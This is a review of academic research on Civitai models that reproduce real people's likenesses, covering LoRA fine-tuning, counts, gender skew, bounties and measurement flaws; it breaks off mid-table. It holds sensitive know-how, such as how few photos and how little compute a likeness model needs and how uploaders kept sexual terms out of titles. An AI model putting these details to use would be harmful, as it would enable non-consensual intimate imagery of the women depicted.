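# Academic studies of deepfake models on Civitai

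## How models of real people are made, shared and counted

Civitai is a website where people share generative AI models, most of them for making images. Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, founded it in 2022. Goldman, in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, describes it as a "passion project" for the community around the image generator Stable Diffusion. Over the following years, users uploaded models that each reproduce the appearance of one real person, nearly always a woman. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) counted almost 35,000 of these in *Deepfakes on Demand*. Civitai banned them in May 2025. Most of the evidence about them comes from researchers who collected the site's public pages in bulk, so the figures depend on how the models work and on what the public pages show.

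Civitai is a model hub, a website where users upload, describe and download AI models. It develops none of the models itself, according to its statement in the child-protection organisation Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*. Hugging Face, a larger hub, hosts AI models of every kind, whereas Civitai concentrates on images and works much like a social network, with profile pages, followers, comments and tips for creators. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports 87,042 models on the site in mid-December 2023. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports 231,252 models thirteen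 months later, along with 40.6 million generated images.

Users tip in Buzz, Civitai's currency. They can buy 1,000 Buzz for one dollar or earn it by taking part in the site. They can also spend it on generating images on Civitai's servers or offer it as payment for a bounty, which is a public request for a model or an image.

### Open-weight and closed generators

An image generator of the kind that Civitai's users share is a neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. It starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into a picture that fits a written prompt. The developer of a closed generator keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through a website or a programming interface, so it can reject a prompt or block a finished picture. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and alter the model on a computer the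 developer can't access. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion made open-weight image generators popular in 2022, and Black Forest Labs' Flux followed in August 2024.

Closed generators usually check their output, and Hawkins and colleagues note that this makes it harder to use them to produce non-consensual pictures of real people. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the filter out. Civitai's on-site generator uses open models but makes the pictures on a company's servers, so a filter there can block those pictures, though not ones made with the same model on a private machine. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes a filter against sexual images on that generator, which the company OctoML then ran. A message on Civitai's official Discord channel warned users that the filter would probably block harmless pictures too.

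### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

A general image generator, or base model, is trained on an enormous number of pictures, but it may draw a particular person badly or not at all. Fine-tuning fixes this by training the model further on a small set of new pictures. The simplest form of fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a second file as big as the first.

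Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked out a much cheaper way. They were at Microsoft and had language models in mind; makers of image models took the method over later. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. When an input x reaches that part of the network, the network computes Wx. Low-rank adaptation freezes W, so that training never touches it, and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is a small number that the user picks. The network now computes

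Wx + BAx.

Every entry of B is zero at the start of training, so the product BA is also zero. The adapted model therefore behaves exactly like the base model until training changes B and A.

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds 1,000,000 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning would adjust all of them. With a rank of 16, B and A each have 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 entries, which makes 32,000 numbers to train and store, or 3.2% of the original. For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, the share is 2r/d, so it shrinks as models get wider. In the language model GPT-3, where matrices are up to 12,288 wide, a rank-4 adapter has about 0.07% as many entries as a square matrix of that width.

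BA can change the output in only r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a few such directions, and found that one or two could be enough for GPT-3. Something similar presumably holds for faces, because the base model can already draw skin, hair and light, and the adapter only has to adjust it to draw one particular person.

Hu and colleagues shrank the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and giving adapters to only some of the matrices. Because adapted versions share one copy of the base model, a hundred of them would need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, since the training software stores no working records for frozen weights. Image generators are far smaller than GPT-3, so with these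 savings a consumer-grade computer can adapt them. The user applies the adapter by adding BA to W, and subtracts BA to restore the original model. Newer variants, such as *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian version of the method, start from the same formula.

These files, called LoRA adapters, make up most of what Civitai's users share. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 data, 84.4% of models were LoRA adapters or a closely related type, and only 8.0% were checkpoints, complete models that can produce pictures on their own. By January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic counted 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters of all types. An adapter works only with a compatible checkpoint, which the user downloads once and can then use with any number of small adapters.

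### Likeness models and intimate images

A likeness model is a model or add-on made to generate images of one identifiable real person. Hawkins and colleagues call this a "deepfake model variant". Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. The studies can observe far more of the models than of the intimate images.

Not every likeness model leads to NCII. People can train one on photographs of themselves, and Wei and colleagues give the example of a satirical deepfake of a politician, which may be innocuous. Whether a likeness model does harm depends on what people generate with it. Its page on the hub reveals little about that, because the uploader chooses the few sample images shown there. The adapter has learned what a person looks like, but the clothes, pose and setting come largely from the prompt and the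 base model. A page that shows a woman only in a winter coat may therefore offer the same file as a page that shows sexual images of her.

Gorwa and Veale point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) that Civitai hosted many models for pornography alongside its many likeness models, which made it easy to combine the two into non-consensual pornography, although the site's guidelines forbade the result. Before the ban, those guidelines mainly covered the images displayed on the site. Hawkins and colleagues found that they prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context" but did not clearly prohibit models of people who had not consented. Uploaders could comply with the wording by keeping such content out of their sample images, and Civitai could not control what people did with a model after downloading it.

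Makers of base models can only partly prevent this. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that they try to remove sexual pictures from their training data, but fine-tuning can restore much of what they remove.

### What an outsider can see

Researchers could study these models without special access because each model on Civitai has a public page with a title, tags, a description and sample images. Software can fetch the same information in bulk through the site's programming interface, and Civitai's documentation lists some requests that work without a login. For each model, the interface also returns the uploader's username, the number of comments, the amount of Buzz received in tips and the total number of downloads, among other fields. Nearly all the studies rely on this metadata and the upload dates, which together are enough to plot uploads by month or count how many models came from one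 account.

Wagner and Cetinic also opened the adapter files, some of which contain the captions their makers used in training. These captions sometimes reveal more than the public description does, but many files have no captions.

Civitai's download figure is a running total for the model's lifetime, so a thousand downloads could come from a thousand people or from fewer people who downloaded each new version. It also doesn't show whether someone used the model once or made ten thousand pictures with it. Comparing sites is difficult because Hugging Face gives researchers monthly downloads instead of lifetime totals. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this may understate Hugging Face's downloads relative to Civitai's.

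Pictures that people generate at home don't appear on the hub unless they post them. Hawkins and colleagues decided for ethical reasons not to run any of the models they found, so they could not test how realistic or how sexual the output was. Models that circulate in private chat groups never get a public page, and a collection of pages misses models that moderators have already removed, so a count of public likeness models understates how many exist. Duplicates, however, raise the count. Hawkins and colleagues kept possible copies of the same model on Civitai and Hugging Face in their detailed sample. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which searched eight hubs for models that people advertise for harmful uses, counted every version and every copy separately.

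Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the Hugging Face pages for likeness models that they examined. This doesn't prove that consent was absent, since an uploader could have had permission and not mentioned it. That probably didn't happen often, given how many of these models depict famous actresses and musicians.

### Three ways to find likeness models

Civitai hosts more than 200,000 models, too many for anyone to read every page closely, so the studies have relied on three kinds of evidence to identify models of real people.

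The simplest way to count models of real people is by the uploader's own tag. Civitai let uploaders mark a model "Celebrity", and Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with that tag after an initial check suggested that almost all of them were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. This method covers the whole site with little effort, but it misses every likeness model whose uploader left the tag off and includes some models that do not belong. Uploaders also choose tags for reasons other than describing their work. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that they add popular tags to get noticed. Wang and colleagues found that some developers put sensitive terms in their descriptions to deter theft, hoping that a stricter hub would block anyone who re-uploaded the model.

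Civitai also kept its own flag, which appears in its data as "poi", for "person of interest". Wagner and Cetinic used it to find models of real individuals. Wei and colleagues used the site's marker for real-person deepfakes to classify images, counting an image as a deepfake if any model used to make it carried the marker. They describe those models as "explicitly reported" deepfakes, which suggests that this marker, too, relied on someone reporting the model rather than on an independent inspection by Civitai. If so, the flag and the tag may miss some of the same models.

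The remaining option is to read the pages and judge by hand, as Hawkins and colleagues did for 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, using names and descriptions. A reader can recognise an actor whom the uploader identifies only by a famous role, which a search for names would miss. But the work is slow and can expose readers to graphic material. To limit that exposure, Ghosh and colleagues used a single annotator in their study of bounties, so no second reader checked the annotator's judgments.

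Language models do the same work faster but make their own errors. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort the 500 most common model tags into themes, and two of the researchers corrected the result by hand. Their "Deepfakes" theme included the tag "realism", which can also describe a photorealistic model that doesn't depict a specific person, so their figure for that theme covers more than models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the person behind each flagged adapter, and kept an answer only if at least two gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This guards against wild guesses, but it favours people with a public record and excludes private individuals whom no language model recognises. GPT-4.1 would not process the most explicit images, so Ghosh and colleagues had to rely on titles and descriptions for those bounties.

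Wang and colleagues used this approach most recently, with data up to May 2026. They searched the hubs with 99 keywords, then had GPT-5 read the text and sample images of each result, first to check that it was a text-to-image model and then to sort it by harmful use. To test the first check, they compared GPT-5 with two human experts on 500 random cases. GPT-5 accepted nothing it should have rejected, and it missed about a tenth of what it should have accepted. These error rates cover only pages that the keyword search found, so they leave out any likeness model whose page matched none of the keywords.

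## The Oxford count of 2025

The figure of almost 35,000 likeness models comes from three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. Hawkins and colleagues collected data up to December 2024, released a preprint on 7 May 2025 and presented the peer-reviewed paper that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The numbers are the same in both versions, including some small mistakes. For the main count, they gathered every Civitai model with the "Celebrity" tag. They then reviewed a smaller set of models by hand, and finally examined the hubs' rules and how much effort it takes to train a likeness model.

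### Models with the "Celebrity" tag

Civitai had 34,439 models with this tag, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times. The paper's introduction gives the number of downloads as "more than 15 million", which is slightly too high. Of these models, 27,549, or 80%, also had a LoRA tag. Hawkins and colleagues list their reliance on the first tag as a limitation. Their total doesn't seem to be far off, since Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 likeness adapters in January 2025 using Civitai's own flag, although the tag and the flag may miss some of the same models.

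The average model had about 433 downloads. The 100 most popular models had 1,432,393 in total, or about 14,300 each, while the other 34,339 averaged about 390. Even so, the top 100 accounted for only 9.6% of all downloads.

The researchers searched Google for the subject of each of the top 100 models. Ninety-seven of the models depict a woman, one depicts a man and two depict mixed groups. Forty-six depict people in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. Because Civitai's download figures are lifetime totals, the list favours models that had been on the site longer.

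Other models depict less famous people. Uploaders tagged 1,165 of the 34,439 models with Instagram, 504 with YouTube, 317 with Twitch and 287 with TikTok, which together make up at most 6.6% of the total. Some of the people in this group were not celebrities in any ordinary sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Hawkins and colleagues refer in the abstract to "Instagram users" with under 10,000 followers, but they give only this one example and don't estimate how many little-known people the models depict. The "Celebrity" tag is also a poor way to find such people, because someone who trained a model on pictures of a neighbour would have little reason to use it.

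### Uploaders, tips and growth

The tagged models came from 2,804 accounts, an average of about 12 each. One account posted 975 models, or 2.8% of the total. Another 1,397 accounts, almost exactly half, posted one model each, together 4% of the total. The other 1,406 accounts averaged about 23 models each. Hawkins and colleagues describe a core group of very active uploaders, whom the hubs could ban, but don't estimate its size. Their figures show that most uploads came from repeat uploaders, but not that a few dozen bans would have stopped most of the uploading.

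Tips on the tagged models totaled almost 1.5 million Buzz (roughly $1,500), or about four cents per model, so it is unlikely that many people uploaded likeness models for the tips. The total excludes bounties and any payments made outside Civitai.

The first model with the tag appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai launched, according to the researchers. Users uploaded almost 2,400 tagged models in December 2024, compared with an average of about 1,325 a month over the whole period. The rise is probably real, but the counts for early months may be too low because older models had more time to disappear from the site before the researchers collected their data. Civitai as a whole also more than doubled in size during 2024, so the growing number of likeness models doesn't mean that they made up a growing share of the site.

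### Evidence of sexual use

The evidence about sexual use comes from what uploaders wrote, because the researchers generated no pictures. The tag "sexy" appears on 4,998 of the models (14.5%), and a tag that identifies the subject as a performer in pornography appears on 2,975 (8.6%). The other sexual tags that Hawkins and colleagues counted appear on between 46 and 221 models each. They don't report how often these tags overlap, so the share of models with at least one of them could be anywhere from about 15% to 24%.

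However, "sexy" is a weak signal on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all models tagged "woman", a higher share than among the "Celebrity" models. People who uploaded models of real people may have avoided the word because Civitai forbade suggestive pictures of them, or they may have had less use for it.

In one of the clearer descriptions, the uploader of a model of a woman who performs in pornography told users that the training pictures were sexual and that the output would tend to be too. But counting words in the descriptions doesn't work well either, because some of the 765 mentions of pornography are requests not to make any. It is reasonable to conclude that people made many of these models for sexual pictures, but we can't determine how many from the metadata.

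### Stable Diffusion and Flux variants

In the second part of the study, the researchers looked at variants of two families of base model, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They searched for models with the base model's name, or the abbreviation "SD", in the title. They dropped models with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They also removed the base models and their compressed copies, and on Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. This left 15,349 models.

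They then judged each model by hand. If a title included a name, they searched Google to find out whether it belonged to an identifiable person. They also included models named after a film or television character, but only if the sample images were meant to show a photorealistic actor rather than a cartoon. They don't report how often two people agreed on a label. Of the 15,349 models, 2,081 were likeness models.

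| Hub and base model | Models examined | Likeness models | Share | Downloads of likeness models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11.2% | 759,049 (lifetime) |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35.3% | 721,705 (lifetime) |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% | 2,280 (one month) |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% | 75,632 (one month) |

Of the 2,081 likeness models, nine in ten were on Civitai and the other 197 were on Hugging Face. The researchers found 716 possible duplicates across the two hubs among all the models they examined, but these could have inflated the count of likeness models by at most 197.

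The download figures for Civitai and Hugging Face cover different periods, which exaggerates Civitai's large lead. A rough correction is possible for Flux, which was only about five months old. Civitai's 721,705 downloads average about 144,000 a month, roughly twice the figure for Hugging Face. Civitai had almost six times as many Flux likeness models, so the average one on Hugging Face was downloaded more each month, unless the two sites count downloads differently.

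Likeness models on Civitai also had fewer downloads on average than the other adapters in the sample. Flux likeness models averaged about 665 downloads, compared with about 1,367 for other Flux adapters. The averages for Stable Diffusion were about 950 and 1,300. This fits a market with a very large number of subjects, each of interest to fairly few people.

### Where the 96% comes from

The most quoted finding about gender is that women make up 96.4% of the subjects of these 2,081 models. Hawkins and colleagues inferred each subject's gender from the name and counted 2,006 women, 74 men and one non-binary person. Their preprint and published version both give totals of 2,008 women and 2,083 models, but the rows add up to two fewer in each case, an error that doesn't change the percentage.

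In the abstract, the researchers mention almost 35,000 models and then write that 96% of "these" target women, which a reader could easily take to mean all of them. The 96% figure comes from a much smaller sample of 2,081 models that had the base model's name in the title and enough downloads to pass the filter. The larger set also leans heavily towards women: uploaders tagged 6,883 of the "Celebrity" models "female" and only 99 "male", though about four-fifths had neither tag. The share of all 34,439 models that target women is probably close to 96%, but the researchers didn't measure it.

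They also marked models as sexual if the title contained an explicit term, or if a likeness model depicted someone who performs in pornography. Of the 2,081 likeness models, 257 (about 12%) were also marked as sexual. None of the 130 Flux models among them had a directly explicit title; they were included because their subjects perform in pornography. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that uploaders may have kept sexual terms out of their titles to comply with the hubs' rules. They may be right, but the titles would look much the same if most uploaders had no sexual purpose.

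### The role of Flux

Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month of Flux's release. Hawkins and colleagues write that Flux "may have" begun a new era for people who want to make deepfakes, and in their discussion they go further and suggest that its release was a seminal moment. They also found that likeness models made up a growing share of Flux adapters on Civitai, reaching 44.3% in December 2024.

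The case for a causal link rests mostly on timing. The monthly counts don't separate models by base model, so they can't show whether the extra uploads in August were Flux adapters. Civitai's data include the base model, so the researchers could have checked. The researchers also refer to a sharp increase on both hubs that month, although their monthly counts cover only Civitai.

Comparing the two families doesn't settle the matter either. The 35% for Flux covers five months at the end of 2024, while the 11% for Stable Diffusion covers more than two years. Users may have turned to likeness models in general during those five months, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for Stable Diffusion adapters from the same period, which would show whether they did. The raw counts are also hard to compare. Users made 1,085 of these models for Flux in far less time than they took to make 799 for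 Stable Diffusion, but the search relied on titles, and uploaders probably had more reason to put "Flux" in a title when it was new.

The December figure of 44.3% appears to come from the filtered sample, in which case an adapter uploaded that month had only a few weeks to reach 250 downloads. The figure would then describe adapters that became popular quickly, and it isn't clear whether that makes the share too high or too low.

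Hawkins and colleagues also write that people did not widely fine-tune many open models before 2024, because fine-tuning was expensive and hard to control. That doesn't fit Wei and colleagues' 2023 data, which already include tens of thousands of LoRA adapters. Flux may well have led people to make more or better likeness models, but people were already making such models cheaply and in large numbers.

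### The hubs' terms in December 2024

In the third part, the researchers compared the two hubs' rules. Hugging Face banned content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", and separately banned sexual content made without consent. None of the likeness models' pages mentioned consent, so the researchers concluded that all of the models probably broke the first rule. Some uploaders there also had usernames that alluded to sexual content. Hugging Face let people report models, but almost 200 likeness models were still available, so the researchers thought it mainly acted after complaints.

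Civitai's terms were looser. The company stated that everyone had a right to their own likeness and that it didn't condone depicting people in ways they hadn't agreed to. People could ask it to remove models of themselves. But the prohibition covered only what the site displayed. In the body of the paper, Hawkins and colleagues therefore conclude that sexual use went against the intent of Civitai's terms but not their wording.

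They drop this distinction in the abstract, where they write that the models violate the hosting platforms' terms of service. That is fair for the 197 models on Hugging Face, but it isn't what they found about the 34,439 on Civitai. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes the May 2025 ban as a change of policy, which also suggests the earlier terms allowed the models.

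Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of children outright, and the researchers found no models made to produce them. They also cite Civitai's report that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and take this as a sign that proactive enforcement can work. The evidence is limited. Thorn published Civitai's progress reports without auditing them, and in the first report Civitai described finding such models as a very manual process. Anyone who reported a model had to show that it had produced the forbidden picture. The researchers also note that people usually share this material in more private places, where their method would not find it.

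### Twenty pictures and fifteen minutes

The paper's best-known practical claim is that making a likeness model takes as few as 20 pictures, a consumer computer and 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test this by training a model. They took the 15 minutes from the title of a YouTube tutorial, and the number of pictures from uploaders, many of whom reported using about 20, and from a Civitai guide that recommended 20 to 30 for Flux. Some of the most popular models were trained on around 200.

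Training a model requires a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The researchers describe this as within reach of a consumer laptop, but at the end of 2024 it meant a top-end desktop card. They also could not compare the quality of a model trained on 20 pictures with one trained on 200. The low number of pictures still matters for people who aren't famous, because many of them have 20 pictures of themselves online but few have thousands.

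### The press summary

*Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) summarised the study for the press on the day the preprint came out. Its main numbers match the paper, but its claims about the models' purpose are stronger. The opening line describes the models as a whole as "intended for the creation of non-consensual, sexualised images of women", whereas in the paper the researchers claim this only about "many" of them. The summary gives "nude" as an example of a tag that signals this intent, though only 77 of the 34,439 models had it. It also gives the 96% figure without the sample size.

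In their summary, Hawkins and colleagues write that many of the most popular models depict people from China, Korea, Japan, the UK and the US, but the paper gives no count by country. They also note that using the models to make intimate images without consent was illegal in some places, including the UK. However, neither the UK nor the US had explicitly banned distributing the tools, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

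Will Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, as he disclosed in the paper. The researchers say in the press summary that Google did not fund or contribute to the research. Google makes a closed image generator, Imagen, and Hawkins is a listed author of the Imagen 3 report that the paper cites. Readers may want to keep this in mind when the researchers compare open models with closed ones. It has less bearing on the counts, which come from public metadata that the researchers collected with code they published.

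## Other studies of Civitai: creators, flagged models and paid requests

### The first large survey

Wei and colleagues gathered the metadata of the models and images then on Civitai, finishing on 15 December 2023, a year before Hawkins and colleagues finished collecting their data. The dataset covers 87,042 models, 2,740,149 images and the 56,779 accounts that had posted them. Wei and colleagues were looking for "abusive" content, which they defined as deepfakes of real people and anything "not safe for work" (NSFW), which is mostly nudity and sex. The NSFW category includes a lot of ordinary pornography and erotic cartoons that depict no identifiable person, so their results about abusive content are only partly about likeness models.

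Wei and colleagues measured deepfakes in two ways. When they sorted models by tag, 20,490 (23.5%) fell under the "Deepfakes" theme, but only 13,516 (15.5%) had Civitai's own flag for real people. By tag, 33.0% of images were deepfakes, but flagged models had produced only 5.5% of images. Wei and colleagues use the larger figures in their list of main findings, but the smaller ones are much closer to a count of likeness models and their output, because the tags also cover photorealistic pictures of people who don't exist.

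Flagged likeness models were less popular than other models, averaging 582 downloads compared with 1,539. Users had posted about 11 pictures made with each flagged model, compared with 28 for each of the others. NSFW models were more popular, averaging 3,843 downloads, more than three times the average for other models. Wagner and Cetinic later listed the 30 most downloaded adapters on the site. The least downloaded of these had 150,484 downloads, about ten times the average for the 100 most popular models in the Oxford count.

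Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to identify the people depicted by the flagged models, extracting 8,297 different names, along with occupations, from the descriptions of 10,170 models. Actresses were by far the largest group, with 3,916 models, compared with 296 for internet influencers and 145 for streamers. These counts contradict the paper's list of main findings, which gives social media celebrities as the most common victims. Pictures of influencers and streamers carried Civitai's NSFW label somewhat more often (14.0%) than pictures of people in entertainment (10.0%).

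Ghosh and colleagues cite this study for the finding that people who make abusive content often gain prominence. The evidence for it is a map of who followed whom on Civitai, with 214,218 accounts and about 1.7 million follows. Wei and colleagues used three measures of a creator's position:

- In-degree is the number of followers.
- Betweenness is higher for accounts that often lie on the shortest chain of follows between two others.
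- PageRank gives more weight to followers who are themselves influential.

Creators who had shared at least three NSFW or deepfake models had 1.5 times the median in-degree of those who hadn't, and 2.6 times the median betweenness. Their PageRank was almost the same (1.003 times as high). Among people who posted images, those who posted NSFW pictures had the advantage, and creators who posted deepfakes without NSFW pictures ranked below them.

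This correlation was measured at a single date, so we can't tell from it whether abusive models brought people followers or whether people who already had followers were more likely to make such models. Another likely explanation is the number of models each creator had posted, which the comparison doesn't adjust for. Someone who uploads 50 models has more chances both to attract followers and to pass the threshold of three abusive ones.

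### Flagged adapters and their training captions

Images across Civitai became more explicit between October 2023 and April 2024. In *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) collected the metadata of 6,546,165 images, including prompts where available, and found that the share Civitai rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73% over that period. They analysed the wording of the prompts but left the models and adapters used to make the images for later work, so the study doesn't show whether likeness models contributed to the rise.

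In that later work, two of the same researchers, Wagner and Cetinic, found that NSFW images grew from 41% of monthly posts in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Of Civitai's 221,304 adapters, 33,804 (15.3%) carried its "person of interest" flag. To identify the people depicted, they stripped version numbers, emojis and disguised spellings from the file names, ran a name-recognition program on the cleaned names, and passed the results to their three language models. After they discarded uncertain answers and merged models of the same person, 8,243 individuals remained. Actors were the largest group for both genders, followed by performers in pornography among women and public figures among men. Most individuals were associated with countries in the Global North, notably the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The true number is probably higher, since the filter removed everyone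 for whom the language models' answers differed.

Wagner and Cetinic also studied the captions used in training. A LoRA adapter learns from pictures paired with captions, which most people generate with software because writing them is tedious. One common program, CLIP Interrogator, writes descriptive sentences and has no explicitly sexual terms in its vocabulary. Other programs use tags from the anime image board Danbooru, which include many sexual terms. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning system for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models. More than 70% matched the Danbooru vocabulary and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator. Among the models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags.

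About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and 5.6% had keywords that typically refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Both figures cover models of every kind, and Wagner and Cetinic give no separate figures for likeness models. A sexual tag is also weak evidence of what an uploader wanted, because it was probably chosen by software that was built for cartoons and may have mislabelled the picture. The researchers argue that the habits of one online community can enter a model through its default tools without anyone intending it.

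Wagner and Cetinic are more critical of Civitai's own design. Users could tip creators and vote for models to be featured in the site's image generator, and Civitai had a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", which ranked people who made models of celebrities. They argue that these features normalised likeness models and rewarded people for making them. They also object to the word "celebrity", since the people depicted included YouTubers and Instagram users who might not be able to afford to have fake pornography of themselves taken down.

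The leaderboard shows that Civitai treated likeness models as a legitimate speciality. Wagner and Cetinic didn't compare uploads before and after it appeared or interview uploaders, so it is unknown whether the leaderboard led to more of these models. Tips were negligible in Wei and colleagues' data, as they were in the Oxford count. The average likeness model had earned 6.6 Buzz, compared with 45.2 for other models. If the site's features encouraged uploaders, recognition probably mattered more than money.

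### Two counts of one site

Wagner and Cetinic's total of 33,804 is within 2% of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues found with the "Celebrity" tag a few weeks earlier. Each team wrote its own software and used different labels, so a serious error in either collection is unlikely. Civitai probably had about 34,000 labelled likeness models at the start of 2025.

The two studies may have counted different models, even though their totals agree. Wagner and Cetinic's figure covers only adapters, while the Oxford figure covers anything with the tag. Nobody has published a comparison of the two lists, so each could contain thousands of models that the other lacks. The agreement also doesn't show how many models had neither label.

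The two counts describe the same website in the same winter, so they can confirm each other's totals but can't be used to estimate how many such models existed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research on harmful image models for looking mostly at individual platforms. Likeness adapters also circulated outside Civitai. Butler (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, reports 156 LoRA files targeting 141 female celebrities on the forum 4chan between June and November 2025.

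Comparing Wagner and Cetinic's count with Wei and colleagues' gives a better measure of growth, since both rely on Civitai's own flag. The number of flagged models grew two and a half times in thirteen months, from 13,516 to 33,804. Their share hardly changed, from 15.5% of all models in December 2023 to 15.3% of adapters in January 2025, so likeness models multiplied because Civitai as a whole grew. This also weakens the case that the Flux base model marked a turning point. Flux may have affected uploads in August 2024, but likeness models had no larger share of the site in January 2025 than a year earlier.

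### Paid requests for real people

Model counts are evidence of supply, while Civitai's bounties are the best source on demand. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, many early bounties were for deepfakes of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

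Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 61% asked for a LoRA adapter and 30% for finished images. The researchers classed a bounty as explicit if any example image attached by the requester had a Civitai rating of R, X or XXX, and 43% of bounties met this criterion. The R rating also covers graphic violence, so "explicit" here doesn't always mean sexual. To check these labels, they ran the images through OpenAI's moderation system, which agreed for 77% of bounties. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52. It rose to 0.63 when they counted R-rated bounties as non-explicit, so much of the disagreement was about borderline images.

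The researchers then looked for requests for real people among the 2,752 non-explicit bounties. One annotator sorted a random sample of 150 into eight themes, and the researchers compared the annotator's labels with those of two language models. GPT-4.1 agreed more closely with the annotator, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a similar measure of agreement) of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 then sorted all the non-explicit bounties and labelled 315 as requests for real people. The annotator reviewed each of these and rejected 16, leaving 299. For the explicit bounties, GPT-4.1 was given only titles and descriptions. It labelled 31 as requests for real people, of which the annotator rejected seven.

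That makes 323 requests for real people, or 6.7% of all bounties. Of these requests, 24 were explicit. The manual review removed false alarms but couldn't recover requests that GPT-4.1 had missed. The test sample contained only 12 requests for real people. GPT-4.1 identified all 12, but a model that misses a fifth of such requests would still do so about 7% of the time. Misses are more likely among the explicit bounties, because a requester could have identified the person in a picture that GPT-4.1 never saw.

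Of the 323 requests, 290 concerned women, 32 concerned men and one concerned a non-binary person. Actors and actresses were again the largest group. In three cases, the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai had no procedure for confirming such claims with the person depicted.

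Ghosh and colleagues don't report how much buyers offered for models of real people. When the data was collected, 84% of all bounties had ended in an award.

### How concentrated the requests were

The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure whether a few people posted most of the requests. If n users post x₁, x₂, … xₙ bounties, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The top of the fraction adds up the differences in bounties posted between every pair of users, and the bottom scales the result. G is 0 if everyone posts the same number of bounties and approaches 1 if one person in a large group posts them all. Suppose three users post one bounty each and a fourth posts five. The differences add up to 24, counting each pair in both directions, and the bottom is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, so G is 0.375.

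G was 0.45 for requests for real people, 0.41 for non-explicit bounties and 0.37 for explicit ones. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the requests for real people, 53% of the non-explicit bounties and 49% of the explicit ones. The differences are modest, and the figures for real people are based on far fewer bounties than the other two. Ghosh and colleagues write in their introduction that a small group drove most of the activity around deepfakes. That description is generous, since the group was a fifth of requesters and posted just over half of the requests.

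Supply was more concentrated than demand. In the Oxford data, half of the accounts posted only 4% of the models, so the Gini coefficient was at least 0.46. It must have been well above that, because the other half ranged from accounts with two models to one with 975. Banning the most active accounts would therefore have removed a larger share of the uploads than of the requests.

### The warning notice and the rule against explicit depictions

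Civitai put a notice on some bounties for real people, stating that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed and giving the person depicted a way to request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the non-explicit bounties for real people but only 58.3% of the explicit ones.

The second percentage is 14 of 24 bounties. With so small a sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. That whole range is below 85.6%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because Civitai didn't publish how it assigned the notice. If it relied on requesters to declare that they wanted a real person, those who meant to break the rules had good reason to leave that out.

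Civitai's rules prohibited explicit depictions of real people during the study period, but users kept requesting them. The 24 cases can't show how many more there would have been without the rule.

### Why estimates of sexual intent differ

The studies give very different impressions of how many likeness models people wanted for sexual pictures.

| Study | Evidence | Share that appears sexual |
|---|---|---|
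| Wei and colleagues | Sexual tags on models in the "Deepfakes" theme | 29% |
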